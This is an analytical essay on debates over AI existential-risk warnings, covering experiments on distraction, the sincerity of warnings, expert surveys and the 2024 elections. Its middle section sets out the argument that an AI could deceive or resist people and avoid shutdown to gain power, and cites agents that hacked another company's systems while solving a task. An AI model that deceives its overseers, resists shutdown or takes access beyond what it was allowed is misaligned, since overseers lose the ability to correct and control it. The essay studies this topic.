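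*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, looks for weak steps in this reasoning. One version of the objection is that talk of existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival, increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and much of the fear, and questions why investment would stop anyone from dealing with present harms. It gives more credit to a related complaint, that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from what their products are doing now.

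These replies are reasonable, but they don't settle whether a person who reads about extinction cares less about biased software. That can be tested.

### Five headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three experiments with 10,800 people in total in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

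One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate problems, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

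Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks (including bias, misinformation and job losses) and benefits. For each outcome, they rated how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the objection is right, the catastrophe headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate risks.

The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with the control group. The last column gives the p-value, which is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values here are adjusted upwards because dozens of tests will produce some low values by chance.

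| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
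| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The warnings had some effect on people's beliefs about catastrophe. A rise of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four raising their answer by one point. Six of the seven results about immediate harm are positive, the opposite of what the objection predicts, but only one of the six is statistically reliable.

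In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment. The third experiment was larger and found a rise of 0.11. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect in the third experiment probably lay between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40. It could have missed a small distraction from immediate harms, but it is very unlikely to have missed a fall of 0.42. The two experiments also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated one statement about each kind of risk, whereas participants in the third rated all the statements.

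Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, and this seems right. They also found that people in every group thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. But people rated the impact of the two about equally, which would be strange if they had pictured the literal end of humanity. Some may have had a vaguer disaster in mind.

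### What the ratings leave open

Participants can rate two problems as very serious without having to choose between them, but a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money for grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this distinction, saying that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle how institutions set their agendas, fund research or direct regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Ministers and funders could create such a gap by listening mainly to the people giving the warnings, even if no voter's opinion changed.

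A committee of Britain's House of Lords decided that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It did not rule out a catastrophe. Its advice shows that politicians can hear the warnings and still put more immediate problems first, but not how often they do. To find out, someone would have to count hearings, bills and grants before and after the warnings of 2023, and estimate what would have happened without them. That would be much harder than running an experiment that shows people headlines, because ChatGPT increased interest in both existential and immediate dangers at about the same time.

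Some summaries of the experiments claim more than the researchers tested. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Hoes checked the claim that existential risks distract from immediate harms, and that it "simply is not true". The post quotes Hoes's announcement of the paper, in which she also denied the claim without qualification. She was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

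### Fear, regulation and resignation

A warning about AI could make people demand rules or convince them that nothing they do will matter, and an experiment by Jungherr and colleagues found some of both. In June 2024 they divided 1,985 Americans into four groups and gave one group a text about campaigns that use AI to deceive voters. In that group, 38 percent wanted the development and use of powerful AI to stop immediately, compared with 29 percent of those who had read nothing. With about 500 people in each group, the nine-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 15 points. The text also left people feeling less in control of their own lives.

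People can evidently feel more powerless and want stricter rules at the same time, which makes sense if they hope the government will do what they cannot. But the text described dishonest politicians, whom a law can punish. A warning that machines will escape everyone's control might produce more resignation, because people would have reason to doubt that a government could help.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The authors, most of whom work for organisations that want stronger public pressure on AI, suggest that existential risk did worst because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate accelerating growth, and find it hard to care about a danger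 unlike anything in their own lives.

The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the headline experiments, in which people who read about catastrophe became slightly more inclined to believe in it. The third is more convincing. A person may believe that AI could end humanity and have no idea what to do about it, but a parent worried about a chatbot can take it away from a child and write to a member of parliament. Trippenbach and colleagues add that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

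If that is typical, the distraction objection is backwards about public attention, since a present harm achieved what three years of warnings about extinction had not. The campaigners therefore advise talking about jobs and children in the hope of winning laws that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This may work, but it could damage trust if people later felt the campaigners had cared about something else all along.

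A longer argument may persuade people more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk at Harvard University, followed by a conversation that gave both sides. Among 89 people who answered questions before and after, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. Those who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. The study was not a randomised experiment and had no comparison group. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried when it arrived. People also gave their second set of answers straight after the event, so the study does not show whether the change lasted.

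### Who gives the warning

None of these experiments varied the person giving the warning, so they cannot show whether people believe a scientist more than a company head or a politician, or whether concern falls when readers learn that other experts disagree. Both questions matter in practice because the public has seldom heard these warnings without a rebuttal. After Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke out in 2014, reporters could quote Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

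*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts each read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. The experiment can show whether some warnings affect experts more than others, but not why, because the texts differ in argument, tone and age as well as author, and Joy's is mostly about other technologies.

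A cleaner experiment would give all readers the same warning and change only its named source, which could be Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman or a senator. Half of the readers could also see a sentence saying that other experts reject the warning. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch used nearly the same design when they replaced a human campaigner with a chatbot.

Few researchers have run experiments in this area. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, and only about 31 of them (12.4 percent) used survey experiments. Hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work, although it is the subject of many of the warnings. Critics and supporters of the warnings have therefore argued for years about the motives of the people who give them, with very little evidence of how much those motives matter to the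 public.

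## Are the warnings credible or alarmist?

Insincerity is the easiest of the four charges in the word "alarmist" to make, and it has the least evidence behind it. Critics have a stronger case when they say that nobody knows how to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. Experts' estimates range from well under 1 percent to 70 percent, depending on the expert and the exact question. This uncertainty is not very reassuring, because many of the experts who are most worried have spent their careers on the technology.

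### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats exaggerated claims about a technology and turns them into fears. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, relays an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is astonishingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns of Meta's "mind-control ray" has believed the sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI, where a warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is powerful.

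Diella is a good example of criti-hype. People who feared that a machine was about to govern Albania had accepted Edi Rama's account of what his chatbot could do. But they were not lying, and Vinsel mostly accuses critics of believing too much. In a later essay, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complains that academics who deplore the harms of technology would rather study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, than the ones already hurting people. That is a fair complaint about what they choose to study, but it doesn't show that anyone who warns about AI is insincere.

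Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper in 2023 that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", meaning AI models that anyone can download and change. According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he said they were therefore creating fear that AI could cause human extinction, which lobbyists used to argue for damaging laws. Business Insider reports that he thought the biggest companies hoped to trigger strict regulation. The motive is plausible, because a company with hundreds of lawyers can cope with a licensing system, but a group of volunteers giving away a model may not.

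Sam Altman's request to the Senate for AI licensing fits Ng's account, but OpenAI's opposition to the California safety bill a year later fits it less well. Ng could answer that large companies want only the rules they have helped to write, but then supporting a law and opposing one both count as evidence against the company. His account also leaves out people who had nothing to gain, such as Norbert Wiener, who had no AI company to protect in 1960, and Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up his job at one before he began to warn. Ng has an interest too, since he runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, but having an interest doesn't make him or the companies wrong.

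If company heads do mean their warnings as advertising, not everyone accepts them. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on a test of a message telling Americans to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a government that wants to regulate AI may not need to convince the public of the risk of extinction first.

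### Which signs of sincerity are hard to fake

Leaving a well-paid job is a greater sacrifice than signing an open letter, which also brings a company head publicity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with him. So did Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* had left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies.

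Refusing an offer is better evidence that a warning is sincere than posting one online, because the attention a post attracts can start a new career. Coxon's thread had over 24 million views. A loss that the person expected at the time is stronger evidence still. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he thought this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he could not have known that it would.

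Coxon also said that executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). His claim contradicts the advertising theory, because someone who exaggerates a danger to sell a product should sound more frightened in public than in private. This is only one man's account of conversations with people he doesn't name, but other employees could confirm or deny it.

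An admission is also hard to explain as marketing when it embarrasses the speaker's employer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that this was his personal view and that he called the risk from present models low. He also said researchers had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe and were not clearly on track to find one.

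Companies' own sacrifices are more ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions that Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model in 2026. The company lost sales, but it also got a great deal of attention for having a product too dangerous to sell, and it could release the model later. But frightening the government is a risky way to advertise, because a company that calls its product dangerous cannot control how officials respond. On June 12 the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, though the company's warnings may not have been the reason.

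Resignations show that some well-informed people believe their own warnings, but they can't be used to estimate how common the fear is, because the most frightened employees are the most likely to leave. Ng may be right about particular lobbyists, but his charge doesn't discredit the warnings in general.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to rule

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, think the warnings rest on a mistake about intelligence. In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals fight for dominance because evolution favoured those that did. AI did not evolve, they argued, so it will have no such drive unless people build one in. LeCun has also said that the cleverest humans are rarely the ones who want to be in charge. Pinker made a similar point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he also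 mocked the idea of a machine clever enough to outwit humanity but too stupid to see that its makers didn't mean an instruction literally.

Their argument works well against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. Credentials can't settle the disagreement, since LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The best reply to sceptics is that power is a useful means to almost any end, so an AI system could seek it without valuing it for its own sake. Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. The argument has six steps, some much weaker than others.

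1. An AI system pursues a goal over time and chooses its actions by their likely results. This is doubtful for a chatbot that answers one question and stops. It is a better description of the agents that companies now want to sell, though nobody knows how stable those agents' goals are.
2. Some things help with nearly every goal, such as money, computing power, information and staying switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. This is the most secure step, but a useful thing may not be worth the trouble of getting it. A robot that fetches coffee has little use for a second power station.
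3. A sufficiently capable system will work this out. Few people dispute it.
4. The system acts on what it has worked out, because nothing in its goals stops it. Most of the disagreement is here. LeCun expects engineers to build in the necessary limits, as they do with other machines. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is a reason to doubt that they can do so for much more capable systems.
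5. People control the things the system needs and would object to its taking them, so it has a reason to deceive or resist them. This follows if the earlier steps hold.
6. The system succeeds. Cleverness alone doesn't achieve this, as any scientist who has advised a government knows. The system would also need money, equipment and people willing to do things for it.

Pinker's joke about the stupid machine doesn't apply to this version of the argument, in which a system understands what its makers meant but doesn't act on it because training gave it some other goal.

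Alex Turner provided some of the best mathematical support for the argument in 2021. He and his colleagues proved that in certain simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps many options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Turner has since warned against applying the result to real AI systems, because training doesn't produce perfect strategists. He also agrees with Coxon, so his own worry presumably doesn't depend on the theorem.

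The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of the whole argument by assigning a probability to each of six steps, assuming the previous ones had happened. His steps differ slightly from those above. His original figures for the years to 2070 were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, reviewers who used the same model came to different probabilities.

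Estimates of the risk can differ widely partly because they multiply the probabilities of several steps, so what may be fairly ordinary disagreements about each step compound. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90 percent chance ends up at 53 percent, while someone who gives each a 50 percent chance ends up at 1.6 percent, more than 30 times lower.

There is now at least one real example of software seeking access as a means to an end. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) cites the 700 OpenAI agents that hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem, although nobody had given them a goal of domination. However, breaking into a computer system is much less than taking over a state.

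The same article quotes David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, as saying that "we are handing over more and more power to it". If people hand over power voluntarily, AI can gain it without wanting it, as Diella did when it was made a minister. So even if LeCun and Pinker are completely right about machines' motives, that doesn't answer the argument about gradual disempowerment.

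### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case against the warnings. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, they argue that AI is "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which are important but change society only as fast as people and institutions can adopt them.

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides divide AI's development and adoption into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers find a method, companies build products with it, and then users and organisations slowly change how they work. There is a big gap between models and products, and testing a model doesn't show whether a product built with it will be useful. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a sudden advance in a laboratory would still take years to reach courts and ministries, giving people time to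 notice and correct problems.

Albania fits the slow-diffusion argument well, since Diella received its title long before it had a procurement system to work in. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a poor fit, because the government gave crude software great authority over people's lives without waiting for the technology to mature. Slow diffusion offers little protection when an agency wants to save money and doesn't look closely at what it is buying.

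Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, according to an outline quoted in Stephens's *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to unforeseen shocks. *The Journal of Things We Like (Jotwell)*, a review of legal scholarship, praises their label "normal technology" as a catchphrase but expects people to misread it. It points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A politician who cites the label as a reason to do nothing has therefore misunderstood it.

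The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2025, and *AI is not normal technology* made many of the same points a year later. The later essay suggests that the idea of AI as a normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it is no better an argument than saying that people warn about AI because they want attention. The more serious objection is that AI could do more and more of the research and administration that now slow its own adoption, whereas electricity could not help to design the next power station. If it does, the history of earlier technologies becomes a worse guide. How much of that work AI can do is an empirical question, and the answer changes every few months.

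Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued, in a 2024 essay, that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates rest on judgment alone. Hinton, who told the BBC that a 10 percent chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, likewise said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

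Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't become religious arguments (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). The details of the predicted extinction are indeed sparse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how a concerned group and a sceptical group worked together to find questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds about the risk from AI by 2100. Their estimates of that risk were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much during the study. The institute expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one point. The groups were closer about the next thousand years, over which the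 concerned group gave severe harm to humanity from AI a 40 percent probability and the sceptics gave it 30 percent, so much of their disagreement was about timing.

Khlaaf is right that the warnings' central claim can hardly be tested in time to act on it, but the claim that AI will not cause a catastrophe this century is just as hard to test. Governments have policies on nuclear war without a reliable estimate of how often it occurs, so the lack of such an estimate does not justify ignoring a danger.

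### What the experts' numbers hide

The most recent large survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project in California that has asked AI researchers about the future since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The table compares this with the previous round and with forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events. The institute's "superforecasters" have good records on short-term questions.

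| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2% |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 5% |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2.4% |
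| AI experts, spring 2026, assuming slow progress to 2030 | The same | 2% |
| AI experts, spring 2026, assuming rapid progress to 2030 | The same | 10% |

A modest shift in opinion can double the researchers' median from 5 to 10 percent, because people answer such questions in round numbers. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The means are well above the medians because a minority is very worried. In the 2024 round, 26 percent of researchers gave a chance of at least 25 percent, while about half gave less than 10 percent. A politician who hears only the median won't learn how widely researchers disagree.

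The median also doesn't show that the same person can be both hopeful and worried. In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions adopted the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the organisation randomly assigned people different versions of the question, and that the median answer to every version was 5 or 10 percent. This is a good response to the complaint about one particular wording,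 but it doesn't account for researchers who found the whole subject silly and did not reply.

Only 10 percent of the 19,874 researchers invited to the 2024 round of the survey responded. Of the 1,489 who answered the question, 51 percent, or about 760 people, gave the outcome at least a 10 percent chance. That is a lot of published researchers to dismiss as cranks, but it is under 4 percent of those invited. The survey can establish that serious worry is widespread among researchers, but not that most of them share it.

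Wording has a large effect on other answers too. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Members of the public are even easier to sway. Their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to one in 15 million when the question was asked differently.

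Even careful forecasters can describe such numbers wrongly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented a new expert panel. Its report gave the probability of rapid AI progress as 23 percent, but the experts had actually predicted that 23 percent of the panel would later say progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the error after a reader noticed it.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of claims by the heads of AI laboratories that superintelligence was imminent. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar divide when they interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence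 Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories.

It isn't clear whom to trust. Laboratory staff see systems that nobody else has seen, but they work with colleagues who believe in those systems. Superforecasters have a track record, but only on questions that were resolved within a few years. Experts may also overrate the dangers they study. In the institute's 2022 tournament, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent, so the gap between the two groups wasn't limited to AI.

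In the 2026 survey, the superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave 62 percent and the public 35 percent. The experts and superforecasters therefore agree that such an event will probably happen, but disagree about whether AI could kill hundreds of millions of people.

Individual estimates are higher still. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 percent, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who estimates 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. Newspapers should stop printing such numbers as measurements of the danger, because they only reflect how worried the speaker is.

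### Earlier panics and the cost of being wrong

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen argued that fear of AI was the latest in a long series of moral panics about new technologies, including electric light, cars and radio. There is good evidence that such panics recur. The psychologist Amy Orben has described how each generation of researchers starts again with the newest medium. Concern about radio has since faded, but in 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films.

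A list of past false alarms can't show how often warnings are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that turned out to be right. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, but companies sold it for cars for most of the century. History also can't offer a precedent for human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. Past panics justify asking for evidence behind a warning, but not assuming that there is none.

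A better argument from proportion is that caution can also do harm. In his letter *Keep Open Source Free*, Ng writes that "the price of slowing down AI progress is too high" because AI, like electricity, does far more good than harm. If AI could help cure diseases, delaying it would also kill people, though nobody could identify them.

The usual reply is that an unnecessary delay is the lesser mistake, because it loses years of benefits, whereas a catastrophe can't be undone. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article cites Molly Kinder, who studies AI and employment, as saying that people regularly go to great lengths to avoid dangers far less likely and less damaging than this one.

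This reply depends on whether delaying advanced AI would save more lives than it lost, which can be roughly calculated. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's about 8.3 billion people would kill 830 million. At the superforecasters' median probability of 2.4 percent by 2100, the expected loss is about 20 million lives. If advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. To save as many lives as it lost, the delay would have to remove 3 percent of the risk, lowering it from 2.4 percent to about 2.33 percent. At the experts' median of 5 percent, the delay would have to remove only about 1.4 percent of the risk.

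So in this example it hardly matters whether one believes the experts or the superforecasters. It matters much more whether a delay would reduce the danger. A year's delay would reduce it if researchers used the time to learn how to control the systems, but might increase it if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on.

The calculation has serious limits. The 1 percent figure for prevented deaths is invented, and a tenfold change in it would change the answer tenfold. The medians may also be the wrong numbers, because an expected loss depends on the mean, which is higher when a minority is very worried. Extinction would be much worse than the loss of a tenth of humanity, and counting future generations would make it worse still. Taken far enough, this reasoning can justify almost any sacrifice to avoid almost any imagined disaster. It is useful only where there is an independent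 reason to take the danger seriously, which here has to come from the evidence for the argument about power-seeking.

### Warnings that may be too mild

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think most of the warnings understate the danger. They argue that intelligence can exceed the human level, and that a system able to rewrite itself will not keep pursuing the goals its engineers specified. Soares told Scripps News that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying." He considers this the most likely outcome, so he thinks Hinton's estimate of 10 percent is too low.

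Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who is usually more measured than Yudkowsky, now also sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. That does not mean he considers it the most likely outcome.

Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a virus, one popular scenario for how AI could cause human extinction, is very hard. He compared it to building with Lego without instructions, because the temperature, order and environment all have to be right or the process fails. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that a clever AI system could trick a human into doing the laboratory work,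 and Soares suggested that it could use an automated laboratory.

Neither answer removes Xing's difficulty, since a tricked human would face the same chemistry. Soares and Yudkowsky can reply that a much more intelligent system would find a way that people haven't thought of. This is possible, but no objection to a particular route could count against it, which is Khlaaf's complaint. Their argument supports serious concern about building such a system, but not near-certainty, which would require every doubtful step in the power-seeking argument to be almost certain.

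If the warnings are right, voluntary commitments and outside inspectors are inadequate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would cover all relevant companies and governments. It claims a broad consensus among experts that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. As evidence, it cites probability estimates of 20 percent from Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei, and a survey in which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That minority is large enough to justify work on the problem, but it isn't a consensus for stopping.

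### The people who own the systems

Other critics think the warnings identify the wrong culprit. The writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that when technology executives imagine an AI that pursues one goal at any cost, they are describing their own companies. He has since said that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism. On this view, talk of machines taking power is convenient for the people who already have power, even if they believe it, because it shifts attention from the technology's current owners to a future AI.

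Many researchers share at least part of this concern. The most common worries in interviews by Field and colleagues were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over the five years to 2030. Even assuming practical safeguards, they gave five of the risks, including the centralisation of power, a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The study's threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since it included losses of $100 billion, which the Forecasting Research Institute counts only as a major harm event.

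The institute also asked experts how likely it is that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance at about 25 percent, five times the 5 percent chance the same panel gave to an AI catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress. Democracies could become authoritarian in this way without any AI system disobeying instructions. Experts who expected more such cases pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

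Chiang's criticism doesn't refute the warnings about loss of control, because owners can also lose control of their systems. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small October 2026 survey of 103 researchers. Most thought the main dangers were how people use AI and its effects on society, but almost two-thirds also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

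The two concerns can still call for opposite policies. A treaty that allowed only a few supervised laboratories to build advanced AI would make an accident less likely but would give whoever ran those laboratories enormous power. Ng's preferred policy of open models would spread the power, but nobody could recall a dangerous model once thousands of people had copied it. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought that certain remedies might be worse than the problem. Anyone who proposes a remedy should have to say who would control AI under it.

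## Warnings checked against events

Forecasts that AI fakes would decide elections have so far been wrong. Warnings that AI systems would do more than people had authorised came true in 2026, though what happened was much milder than losing control of a state. The worst harm to citizens came from simple software that officials trusted too much. Lawyers and an ombudsman gave the most precise warnings about it.

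### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it. That month, an automated phone call using a copy of President Biden's voice asked New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that many people expected that year's presidential election to be the "first AI election". In May the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warned that people could use AI to fake political endorsements or confuse voters before the British general election, according to The Independent's *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says*.

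Sam Stockwell, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that false material made with AI had meaningfully affected election results in 2024 (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). There was little of it compared with ordinary false claims by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed it often agreed with it already. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the institute found far more of it in the American campaign than elsewhere, but still only a moderate amount.

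Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines every case of AI use in the 2024 elections that the magazine *Wired* had collected worldwide. In 39 of them, nobody had meant to deceive. One Californian candidate, for example, had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a copy of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, and the estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. They argue that making a false claim was already easy, and that AI does little to help with the harder tasks of getting it in front of people and finding some who want to believe it.

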